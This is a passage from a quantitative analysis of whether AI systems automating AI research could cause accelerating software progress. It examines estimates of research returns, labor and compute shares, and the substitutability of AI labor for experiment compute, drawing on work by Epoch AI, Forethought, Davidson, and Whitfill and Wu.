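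Surveys suggest that the effect could already be this large, although people judge their own productivity poorly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. They also cite a fourfold figure from researchers at Anthropic, which they consider very likely too high. If the gains in the METR survey had built up evenly over two years, on top of headcount growth of 0.85 a year, labor would have grown at between 1.02 and 1.20 a year, and the labor-based r would be between 1.08 and 0.92 instead of 1.29. With a fourfold gain, it would be 0.71.

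The effect on the labor-plus-compute index is smaller, because the chips that run AI researchers are part of the research compute. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude from OpenAI's statement that research input must now be growing much faster than before. But the shift from experiments to AI labor is not enough to show this. With M for research inference compute, s_M for its share of spending, and a single price for all compute:

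s_X × g_X + s_M × g_M = (s_X + s_M) × growth of (X + M)

When a company moves chips from experiments to AI researchers, M grows and X shrinks by the same amount, so their total doesn't change. The index grows faster only if total research compute grows faster, no matter how fast M grows. For a small shift, no change in the index is the correct result if the company was minimizing its costs, because the last dollar of compute brought the same gain in both uses.

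A company makes a large shift when its AI systems have become better at research, so each chip gets more done. An index that counts only chips leaves out this improvement. Suppose the amount of research that AI systems do per chip triples every year. If these systems account for 5 percent of research spending, counting the improvement adds 0.055 to the growth rate of the index, and r calculated from OpenAI's figures falls from 0.96 to 0.91. If they account for 20 percent, r falls to 0.80. These shares are hypothetical.

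Using headcount as the input measure can overstate r without limit. If a company stopped hiring while its AI systems kept improving its software, its staff growth would be zero and the estimated r would be infinite, even if new ideas were becoming much harder to find.

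## How automated researchers enter a takeoff model

A takeoff model applies an r estimated from past data to a future in which AI systems do the research, so the input used to estimate r must be the one that automated researchers increase in the model. An r based on headcount reflects a period in which staff grew and computing power grew even faster, while an r based on the labor-plus-compute index reflects a period in which both inputs grew together. Neither matches a company whose AI workforce grows while its stock of chips stays the same.

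One more number makes the rule easier to apply. Let f be the percentage by which research input rises when software efficiency rises by 1 percent. Research input is then proportional to A^f, and the law of motion becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λf − β)

Growth accelerates if λf is larger than β, or equivalently if r × f exceeds 1. In the simplest takeoff model, research input rises one for one with software efficiency, so f is 1 and r has to exceed 1. If f is one half, r has to exceed 2.

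### Research on a fixed stock of chips

When AI systems supply all the research labor and the stock of chips is fixed, f equals labor's share of research spending.

1. Research input combines experiment compute and labor: R = X^s_X × L^(1 − s_X). The growth rate of this R is the labor-plus-compute index.
2. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. So L = c × A, where c depends on how many chips the company sets aside for them.
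3. Experiment compute, X, stays constant. R is therefore a constant times A^(1 − s_X), and f is 1 − s_X.
4. Growth accelerates only if (1 − s_X) × r is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill use the same condition. They put compute's share at about two thirds, so they divide all their estimates of r by three, which brings every one below 1.

For OpenAI, efficiency grew at 1.1 a year, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. With compute at two thirds of spending, r is 0.96 when measured against the spending-weighted index of compute and staff. Multiplying this by labor's share of one third gives a corrected value of 0.32. An analyst who used headcount alone would get an r of 1.29 and predict acceleration. The table shows how the corrected value depends on compute's share.

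| Compute share of research spending | r on the index | Corrected for fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (headcount only) | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 16% | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| 40% | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 59% | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 67% | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 0.93 | 0.23 |

The corrected value passes 1 only if compute's share is below about 16 percent. To see why, substitute the formula for r into the condition and rearrange:

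(1 − s_X) × (g_A − g_L) > s_X × g_X

Software efficiency grew 0.25 a year faster than staff, while compute grew at 1.3 a year. The capital share therefore has to be below 0.25/(0.25 + 1.3), or 16 percent, for the value to exceed 1. Even the 20 percent share from American industry statistics, which is probably far too low for an AI company, gives a value below 1.

Faster software progress raises this limit to 24 percent if efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year and to 53 percent if it grew tenfold, but both are below the 59 percent in OpenAI's 2024 budget. At a share of two thirds, r would have to exceed 3, which would mean efficiency had grown more than 31-fold a year.

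Greenblatt's inputs bring the corrected value much closer to the threshold because he gives compute a weight of only 0.4. The value is 0.79 if efficiency triples each year and 0.99 if it quadruples, which is the top of his range. These values assume that AI researchers become faster. If they become more numerous instead, his penalty for duplicated work lowers the values to 0.55 and 0.70.

The correction changes the forecast from accelerating growth to slowing growth. If λ is 1 and efficiency is still tripling every year when AI systems take over, the growth rate doubles after two years with the headcount r of 1.29, but halves after about 15 months with OpenAI's corrected value of 0.32.

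Progress can still surge when the value is below 1, because automation may suddenly add a lot of labor. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. If λ is 1 and labor's share is one third, progress is initially 9.7 times as fast (the cube root of 900). On OpenAI's figures, efficiency would then rise about 20-fold in the first year and 2.4-fold in the second, compared with threefold per year before automation.

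### What each mismatch assumes

Comparing a headcount r with 1 credits people with gains that came from compute. The size of the error depends on how much of the past growth in research input came from labor:

corrected value = headcount r × labor's part of past input growth

At OpenAI, staff growth contributed 0.28 of the input index's growth rate of 1.15, or about 25 percent. Multiplying the headcount r of 1.29 by 0.25 gives 0.32, as before. The headcount r needs no correction if compute didn't grow, because labor accounts for all of the growth in input. If labor and compute grew equally fast, the headcount r should be multiplied by labor's share of the budget.

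The same formula applies to the estimates from author counts. If SAT researchers' computing power had doubled every two years and made up half of their costs, labor would have accounted for only 19 percent of the growth in research input. The simple ratio of 4.17 would then fall to 0.81 after correction.

Comparing an index r with 1 makes a different assumption, that f is 1, so experiment compute has to grow in step with AI labor. Every time software efficiency doubled, the company would have to double its experiment chips. That may happen for a while, but a model that assumes it no longer describes software progress on fixed hardware.

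Cunningham and colleagues model the growing-compute scenario separately. Better AI raises revenue or economic output, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. They expect this loop to be slower than the software-only loop, and they would need five more elasticities to estimate it. Past revenue is also a poor guide to how many chips AI companies could buy as AI improves, because outside investors finance much of their spending.

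Comparing a spending-based r with 1 assumes that the research budget doubles whenever software efficiency does. It also assumes that past price changes will continue, although running more copies of an AI system does not push up salaries the way hiring scarce researchers does.

In practice, compute would probably keep growing after automation, though not necessarily in step with software. Suppose that compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers both continue to grow at 1.3 a year. AI labor then grows at 1.3 plus the growth rate of software efficiency. With r at 0.96 and labor's share at one third, efficiency growth settles at a constant rate:

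g_A = r × 1.3 / (1 − (1 − s_X) × r) = 1.24 / 0.68 = 1.83

That is about 6.2-fold a year, or 1.7 times as many doublings per year as a threefold gain. So automation can permanently speed up progress even when the corrected value is only 0.32, as long as the chip supply keeps growing exponentially.

### Training efficiency and the cost of running AI researchers

In the takeoff model so far, AI labor rises one for one with A. But most estimates of software progress measure the compute needed to train an AI model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run the model.

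*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model of the same capability by a factor of two to four. The estimate is based on the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how to divide training compute between a larger model and more data, which found that the amount of data should grow in proportion to model size. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, so it grows roughly with the square of model size. If a better method cuts the required training compute to a quarter, the model can be half as large and needs about half as much compute to run. The saving is fourfold if the method shrinks only the model and leaves the amount of data unchanged.

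AI labor would then rise 0.5 to 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in training efficiency. The corrected value for OpenAI would be between 0.16 and 0.32.

An analyst can get the same result by measuring the efficiency of running models directly. If it grew at 0.55 a year, half as fast as training efficiency, dividing by the index growth of 1.15 would give an r of 0.48, and multiplying by labor's share would give 0.16. It is a mistake to use training efficiency in the estimate and then treat the result as if it described the efficiency of running AI researchers.

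Companies can also make models cheaper to run in ways that a training measure doesn't capture, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, sending easy tasks to smaller models, or storing a model's numbers less precisely. The same paper therefore puts r between 1 and 2, with a value above 1 fairly likely, when it counts only savings in running costs.

That range is too high for research on fixed hardware, because it is calculated from the author count for computer vision without adjusting for the fact that experiment compute would stop growing. The paper's own takeoff model gives labor a share of one half. With that share, the range would be 0.5 to 1 if compute and the number of authors had grown equally fast.

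More efficient training also brings no benefit until the company trains a new model. If progress accelerates, training runs have to get shorter, which uses up some of the efficiency gains. When the paper assumes that each doubling in the pace of progress uses up one extra doubling of software, the results barely change.

### When better software makes experiments cheaper

The fixed-compute condition measures experiment compute in chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the relevant input is the number of experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Labor and experiments then both rise in proportion to A, so f is 1 and the condition only requires r to exceed 1.

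At first, this seems to put OpenAI's index r of 0.96 almost at the threshold. But if better software makes experiments cheaper in the future, it presumably did so in the past. Past research input then grew faster than the index suggests, because each chip also ran more experiments every year. Adjusted for software, experiment compute grew at 1.3 plus 1.1, or 2.4 a year:

g_R = 1/3 × 0.85 + 2/3 × 2.4 = 1.88

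r = 1.10 / 1.88 = 0.58

The consistent comparison is therefore between 0.58 and 1, because an analyst who uses 0.96 counts cheaper experiments in the future but not in the past.

The two calculations lead to the same forecast, even though 0.58 is closer to 1 than 0.32 is. For the adjusted r to exceed 1, compute's share must again be below 16 percent. Growth also slows at the same rate. With λ at 1, β is 1.05 when the analyst counts chips and 1.71 when the analyst counts experiments, but the growth rate halves after about 15 months in both cases.

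The two versions agree because β measures the net effect of better software on later progress. When the analyst counts chips, β already includes the benefit of experiments needing less compute, which partly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When the analyst counts experiments, that benefit moves into research input, and β rises to compensate. Forethought's argument can change the forecast if software reduces the compute needed per experiment faster than it did in the past, and it matters more if labor can't easily replace experiments.

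Forethought considers the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. On this view, better software lets a company run more experiments at an old level of capability, but no more of these near-frontier ones. Forethought replies that companies may be able to learn enough from smaller experiments. It also argues that the objection implies a slowdown in algorithmic progress that has not happened. Progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which has reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run.

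Estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues support the claim about training runs: training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of experiments that can be run with any fixed fraction of the largest training run's compute falls by 18 to 34 percent a year.

Under the consistency rule, the objection about near-frontier experiments strengthens the case for acceleration. If these experiments are the second research input and their number stayed constant in the past, all the growth in research input came from labor, so the r of 1.29 estimated from headcount is the right one to compare with 1. If their number fell, the correct r is even higher.

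One possible reason is that these experiments kept getting larger. Each new generation of hardware let researchers look for methods that work only at scales nobody had tried before. On fixed hardware, they would run out of new scales to try. This explanation fits Josephson's finding that the most valuable improvements take the most compute to find and validate. If it is right, the size of experiments is also a research input, and it would stop growing when the hardware does.

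### Smarter AI researchers

Better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, so f could be much higher than labor's share. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* accounts for this by measuring all software progress in copies. An improvement counts as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies would.

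The paper starts from the estimate for computer vision and adjusts it in five steps. The result already includes labor's share, so the right threshold is 1.

| Step | Reason | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Computer vision efficiency and number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and other work after pretraining adds further gains | 4 |
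| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers have no new hardware scales to explore | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns decline as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The paper spreads the probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58 percent of it above 1.

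The factor of two for capability is the largest upward step. It means that a doubling of training efficiency, when used to build a more capable model, is worth as much as two doublings of the number of copies. The paper cites small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Both are indirect evidence about AI research, and the paper calls the conversion speculative.

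Even so, on OpenAI's figures, a factor of two would raise the corrected value only from 0.32 to 0.64, short of the 1 needed. To reach 1, each doubling of training efficiency would have to be worth more than three doublings in the number of AI researchers. But if software efficiency had grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, the factor of two would raise the corrected value to 1.33.

The weakest step is the reduction for compute. The starting value of 1.4 comes from a headcount, so the consistency rule requires multiplying it by the fraction of past input growth that came from labor. With the paper's labor share of one half, and with compute and researchers growing equally fast, this step should reduce r from 4 to 2, not to 3. The remaining steps would then bring r to about 0.8. With the same relative uncertainty, the probability that r exceeds 1 would be 39 percent.

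The paper justifies the smaller reduction by pointing out that rising compute has not increased the number of near-frontier experiments and that work after pretraining depends less on large experiments. These arguments are reasonable, but a reduction of a quarter is correct only if the number of useful experiments grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. In computer vision, where the number of authors grew by 89 percent a year, useful experiments would have had to grow by about 24 percent a year, and the paper has no data on whether they did.

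The step for hardware scale also relies on comparing two estimates. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled every 9 months. OpenAI measured progress toward a fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. The paper attributes the whole difference to researchers exploiting new hardware scales, although the estimates may differ for other reasons.

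In this model, lowering r from 1.2 to 0.8 makes progress slow down instead of speed up, but it affects the first few months less than that reversal suggests. Each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(p × (1 − 1/r)), where p is 0.3. The value of p is low because the model allows for duplicated work and gives labor only half the weight in research. Software has to double 20 times for the pace to double when r is 1.2, and about 13 times for it to halve when r is 0.8.

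The paper assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. If r stayed constant, 13 doublings would take about four months with r at 1.2 and just under seven with r at 0.8. Most of the early progress comes from the initial jump in labor, and r matters more later. The paper estimates about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, but only about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into one, because that usually requires r to stay high for a long time.

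### A condition based on measured capabilities

Counting copies is one way to connect software efficiency to research input. Cunningham and colleagues connect them through measured AI capabilities. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

r × (research effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to A) > 1

Multiplying the two responses gives f, the percentage rise in research input from a 1 percent rise in software efficiency. This approach requires evidence on how much more research gets done when AI improves, but not an estimate of how many copies of a less capable AI researcher a more capable one is worth.

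The takeoff model measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score. In past AI systems, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) added roughly 6.5 points. The model assumes that software efficiency has the same effect as compute, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. This assumption may be too optimistic when hardware is fixed if some algorithmic improvements work only in larger training runs.

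With their r of exactly 1, the break-even response is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if adopting the newer model raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

Their rough estimate of the actual response is a 9 percent productivity gain per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over 16 points, that gain is (ln 4)/16, or 0.087 per point.

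With that response, f is 6.5 × 0.087, or 0.56. Since r is 1, the product of r and f is also 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. The conclusion would reverse if r were above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

If efficiency triples each year, none of the input measures for OpenAI gives an r of 1.8. Even headcount, with an r of 1.29, gives a product of only 0.73. A higher output figure could reverse the conclusion. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research input tripled, r would be 2.1 and the product 1.18. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some earlier analyses of a software intelligence explosion relied on overly conservative estimates. But the paper suggests that much of the measured progress may come from scaling up a few innovations that work better with more training compute, and those gains would not continue on fixed hardware.

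The estimate of 9 percent is probably too high for this calculation. Cunningham and his co-authors doubt the fourfold gain, and they note that speeding up people's work raises total research effort by less than the speedup, because labor is only one input. If labor has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in labor raises research effort by only about 3 percent per point, and r would have to exceed 5.3. If labor had all the weight but the true gain were 1.4- to 2-fold, as in METR's survey of technical workers, the threshold for r would be between 3.6 and 7.3.

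An average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and his co-authors think that each point now adds more to research than it used to. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine points, each would have raised research effort by 15 percent, the break-even rate. Surveys with each new model would show whether the gain per point is rising, especially if they measured completed research instead of how productive people feel.

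Budget data offer another way to estimate the response. Cunningham and his co-authors multiply two numbers: the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and the value of more capability relative to more copies. Older estimates of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute imply that one point on the index is worth between 0.15 and 0.3 in the logarithm of the number of copies. A doubling of training efficiency is then worth between one and two doublings of copies, and the upper end matches the factor of two in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

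If r is 1, AI researchers would have to account for about half of research spending to reach the break-even response at the upper estimate. At the lower estimate, even all of the spending would fall slightly short. If AI researchers took over labor's entire one-third share, f would be between 0.33 and 0.65. With OpenAI's r of 0.96, the product of r and f would be between 0.31 and 0.62, close to the range of 0.32 to 0.64 from counting copies. The two methods agree partly because they use the same labor share. The evidence on capability is also weak because it combines studies of different tasks and older models.

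Acceleration might not last after the threshold is passed, because f can fall. AI systems may be much better at improving some parts of AI development than others, particularly those whose results they can check easily. Cunningham and his co-authors give the example of two processes that a developer needs and whose compute requirements add together. If each uses half of the compute and AI researchers can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double, however much they improve it.

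## Evidence on whether labor can replace experiment compute

The fixed-hardware threshold of (1 − s_X) × r assumes that labor's share of research spending stays the same however abundant AI researchers become. That is reasonable for small changes. But if research labor grows 900-fold while the stock of chips stays the same, another researcher may add almost nothing, or nearly as much as before. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, so an index that combines them must include it as an additional parameter.

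### The constant-elasticity index

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, a company that minimizes its costs uses about σ percent more compute per researcher. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* combines the two inputs in a standard formula that keeps σ constant:

R = [s_X × X^ρ + (1 − s_X) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

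Here X and L are multiples of their current levels, so both start at 1, and s_X is compute's current share of research spending. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the constant-share index. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The table shows what happens when labor grows 900-fold, compute stays constant and compute starts with two thirds of spending.

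| σ | Rise in research effort | Labor's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | none | 0% |
| 0.7 | 2.4-fold | 3% |
| 1 | 9.7-fold | 33% |
| 2.58 | 157-fold | 97% |

The condition for lasting acceleration on fixed hardware depends on which side of 1 σ lies.

- If σ is above 1, labor's share rises toward 100 percent as AI researchers multiply, and r only has to exceed 1. OpenAI's index value of 0.96 would just miss this threshold, and the 1.09 implied by 3.5-fold yearly software progress would pass it.
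- If σ is exactly 1, labor's share stays constant, and r has to exceed 1/(1 − s_X), or 3 in this example.
- If σ is below 1, labor's share falls toward zero, and no value of r is high enough.

The last case occurs because research effort, R, has a ceiling. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so R can never exceed s_X^(1/ρ). Once R is close to that limit, further gains in software efficiency add almost nothing to research effort but still make the next idea harder to find, so the growth rate falls. Growth could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a team of human researchers of fixed size could then cause an explosion too.

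Progress can still accelerate for a while. Suppose r is 3, σ is 0.7, and labor and compute each start with half of spending. Progress accelerates at first because r times labor's share is 1.5, which is above 1. By the time AI labor has grown fivefold, labor's share has fallen to a third, so the product is down to 1 and the acceleration ends.

### What AI companies' purchases imply

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For a company that minimizes its costs, the formula implies:

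ln(X/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

Here w is a researcher's pay and p is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of log compute per employee against the log price ratio is therefore an estimate of σ. Each company has its own constant, which removes permanent differences between companies.

The main estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of compute would lead a company to use 31 percent more compute per employee. Its compute bill would therefore rise relative to its wage bill, which is roughly what happened at the companies.

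Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give a similar result. If pay was constant and each dollar bought 30 percent more compute every year, compute per employee grew at 0.71 a year while its price relative to pay fell at 0.26, which gives a σ of 2.7. If pay instead rose by 20 percent a year, σ is 1.6.

### Experiments that grow with the frontier

Whitfill and Wu also fit a version in which experiments have to keep pace with the largest models. It replaces experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

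E = x × X/T

T is the compute a company uses to train its models, and x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment with a thousandth of the frontier compute is informative enough, x is 1,000.

In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is less than one standard error from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

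The two versions give such different results because they use different input measures. A unit of compute became much cheaper over the period, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. With training compute growing at least fourfold a year and each dollar buying 30 percent more compute annually, the price of such an experiment would roughly triple every year. Compute's share of spending rose in either case, which points to substitutes if the input was getting cheaper and complements if it was getting more expensive.

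Better software does not increase the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run because, as Chan and colleagues note, it makes experiments and frontier training runs more efficient by the same proportion. A company could avoid this limit by using less and less compute to train models of a fixed capability, but it would have to stop making them more capable.

### How reliable the two estimates are

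Whitfill and Wu tried several variations. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | σ with total compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
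| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar. But changing how compute prices are calculated lowers the estimate to 0.89, which is below the critical value of 1 and makes labor and compute weak complements instead of substitutes. The estimate for 2020 onward, the period most like the present, is less than one standard error above 1.

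The sample is also small, with 27 yearly observations from four companies, 11 of them from DeepMind. Whitfill and Wu had reliable pay data only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled in the rest with rough estimates from sources such as job postings and salary websites. When they allow for errors in the data, the standard errors of the main estimates rise to 0.66 and 0.42.

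Wages may respond to the same events as compute purchases. If a new technique makes researchers more valuable and also lets each of them use more chips, pay and compute per employee rise together, and the estimate of σ is too high. Whitfill and Wu address this by using only the variation in pay that local wages for skilled workers can explain, which barely changes the estimates. However, this doesn't help if local wages and compute per employee both just rose over time.

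A more serious problem is that companies may have bought compute for reasons unrelated to its price. Larger models turned out to be valuable, and investors supplied the money to train them. In the OpenAI example with constant pay, suppose compute per employee would have grown by 57 percent a year even if prices had not changed. The price change would then explain only 0.26 of the 0.71 growth rate, and σ would be 1 instead of 2.7.

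A separate problem with the near-frontier estimate is that it assumes a constant number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As a result, X/T never changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias σ if the true ratio was also constant.

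It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, because the dependent variable, X/L, is one third of T/L, and T is also an explanatory variable. The close fit, with an R² of 0.98, is therefore weak support for the model. The regression tests whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when labor was relatively expensive. They didn't, but companies competing to hire might keep their staff despite high pay even if they could replace people with chips.

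Taken literally, the near-frontier version also has the odd implication that total research effort did not grow, however many people the companies hired. This follows if people and experiments are strong complements and the number of experiments was constant. Steady software progress would then require β to be about zero, meaning ideas are not getting harder to find. Adding AI researchers would not speed up progress, but progress would not slow down either, unless hardware was fixed and the growing size of experiments had been helping.

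In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the study's findings inconclusive because it is unclear whether researchers need more experiment compute as training runs grow. Chan and colleagues also describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. But the Transformer improves large training runs much more than small ones, so a small experiment could have greatly understated its value.

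### The speed ceiling from manufacturing

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that complementarity this strong would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had risen tenfold.

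Forethought's Tom Davidson used such estimates to calculate a maximum speed of software progress. With equal weights on labor and compute and a ρ of −0.4, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.7, unlimited labor multiplies the pace by 0.5^(1/−0.4), or about 5.7. If σ is exactly 0.7, the multiplier is about 5. The table also shows the maximum for a company that spends two thirds of its research budget on compute.

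| ρ | σ | Maximum speed, compute share one half | Maximum speed, compute share two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

Davidson was unsure how Epoch AI had arrived at a gain of less than tenfold, but the law of motion gives a similar figure. Suppose unlimited AI labor arrives all at once, λ and β are both 1, and efficiency had been tripling every year. Progress starts 5.7 times as fast as before and slows as ideas get harder to find. After nine months it is back to its old pace, and efficiency has risen 5.7-fold, compared with 2.3-fold without the AI labor.

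### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives seven reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in manufacturing. One is that economic estimates of σ are messy and deserve little weight. This is true, but it is equally a reason to distrust high estimates. Another is that better software lets experiments use less compute, but this changes the forecast only if the compute needed per experiment falls faster than it did in the past.

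Applying manufacturing estimates to AI research requires extrapolation, because manufacturing studies usually observe changes of about twofold in the ratio of labor to capital, while automation could raise research labor by orders of magnitude. The formula shows how little we can learn from such data. In the table, labor and compute start with equal shares and compute stays constant.

| Rise in labor | Research effort if σ is 0.7 | If σ is 1 | If σ is 2.58 |
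|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.38-fold | 1.41-fold | 1.47-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 100-fold | 3.7-fold | 10-fold | 35-fold |

The three cases are almost indistinguishable after labor doubles. Davidson is right that 0.7 is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase in labor. Whitfill and Wu's 2.58 is a poor basis for that prediction too.

The manufacturing estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was sixfold, slightly above the 5.7-fold ceiling that is supposed to hold for unlimited labor of any quality. If this guess from only eight people is right, either σ is higher than 0.7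 or skill lets researchers get more out of each experiment, which the formula leaves out.

Davidson finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because a company with abundant labor could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimize all its code. If labor and compute have equal weights, a maximum speed of about 30 implies a ρ of −0.2, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. If compute has two thirds of the weight, the same maximum speed implies a ρ of about −0.12. Both estimates depend on Davidson's judgment about the maximum speed, which he formed partly by talking to AI researchers and which has not been checked against a direct measurement.

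He also argues that within this range, compute would matter little until AI labor grew by about five orders of magnitude. The formula gives a less favorable result. With equal weights and a 900-fold rise in labor, research effort rises 30-fold if ρ is 0 but only 10-fold if ρ is −0.2. A tenfold speedup would still be large, but labor's share would have fallen to 20 percent by then, so r would have to be almost 5 for progress to keep accelerating.

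Studies of longer periods tend to find a higher σ, often close to 1. Davidson cites Charles Jones's explanation that when many workers arrive suddenly, they are short of equipment at first, but firms then invent ways of working that need less of it. A manufacturer might take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks.

This is probably his best argument against applying a σ of 0.7 to AI, but a σ of 1 still wouldn't produce acceleration on OpenAI's figures, because it brings back constant shares and a corrected value of 0.32. For acceleration, adaptation would have to raise σ above 1 or make compute less important. If developing new research methods requires experiments, scarce compute would slow that adaptation too.

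As an extreme example, Davidson imagines AI researchers calculating the results of experiments in their heads, so that labor replaces compute entirely. He doesn't think this is practical. It also wouldn't help on a fixed stock of chips, because the AI researchers run on chips too and would need far more of them to do the calculations than the experiments would.

The constant-elasticity formula treats research as a single process limited by its scarcest input. Davidson argues that a company needs only one route to better AI that is not limited by compute, such as improving the tools around a model or learning from small experiments. Such a route would raise the limit on progress, but it would also have to offer enough improvements for progress to continue. Josephson's finding about how much compute the most valuable improvements require suggests that the routes needing little compute may run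 out sooner.

Learning from small experiments could get around even the near-frontier version, because it raises x. Suppose that before automation, x grew at a rate g_x while X/T stayed constant, and the number of experiments was the only limit on research. Research effort then grew at g_x, so r was g_A/g_x. After automation, progress accelerates only if each 1 percent gain in efficiency raises x by more than the g_x/g_A percent it did before. AI researchers' ability to extrapolate would therefore have to improve faster, relative to software progress, than human researchers' ability did.

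Overall, Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

### When the weights change

A σ below 1 rules out lasting acceleration only if the weights in the formula stay constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. The weights change as AI gradually takes over more of the tasks. Tadepalli assumes, rather than estimates, a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

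With that σ, every halving of the human-only share of tasks raises the limit that human labor places on research almost sixfold. Acceleration can last if this share shrinks fast enough and the cost of running AI researchers falls fast enough. Each condition holds only if its own measure of returns exceeds 1. Tadepalli's baseline values are 3.45 for the shrinking share and 1.07 for running costs. In 49 percent of simulations, both measures exceed 1, though Tadepalli cautions that this percentage is not the probability of an explosion.

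The model leaves out experiment compute, so these results do not show that experiment compute is unimportant. The only compute it includes is used to run AI researchers, and its measure of research input is staff growth of 0.86 a year. Using the OpenAI index growth of 1.15 instead would lower the estimate from 1.07 to 0.80, before any correction for fixed experiment compute.

The same mathematics could apply to tasks that need experiments. With a σ of 0.7 and research input growing at 1.15 a year, the share of such tasks would have to shrink by about 29 percent a year. OpenAI's spending on compute has instead grown faster than its spending on staff. But compute was getting cheaper, so the company had little reason to look for research methods that used less of it.

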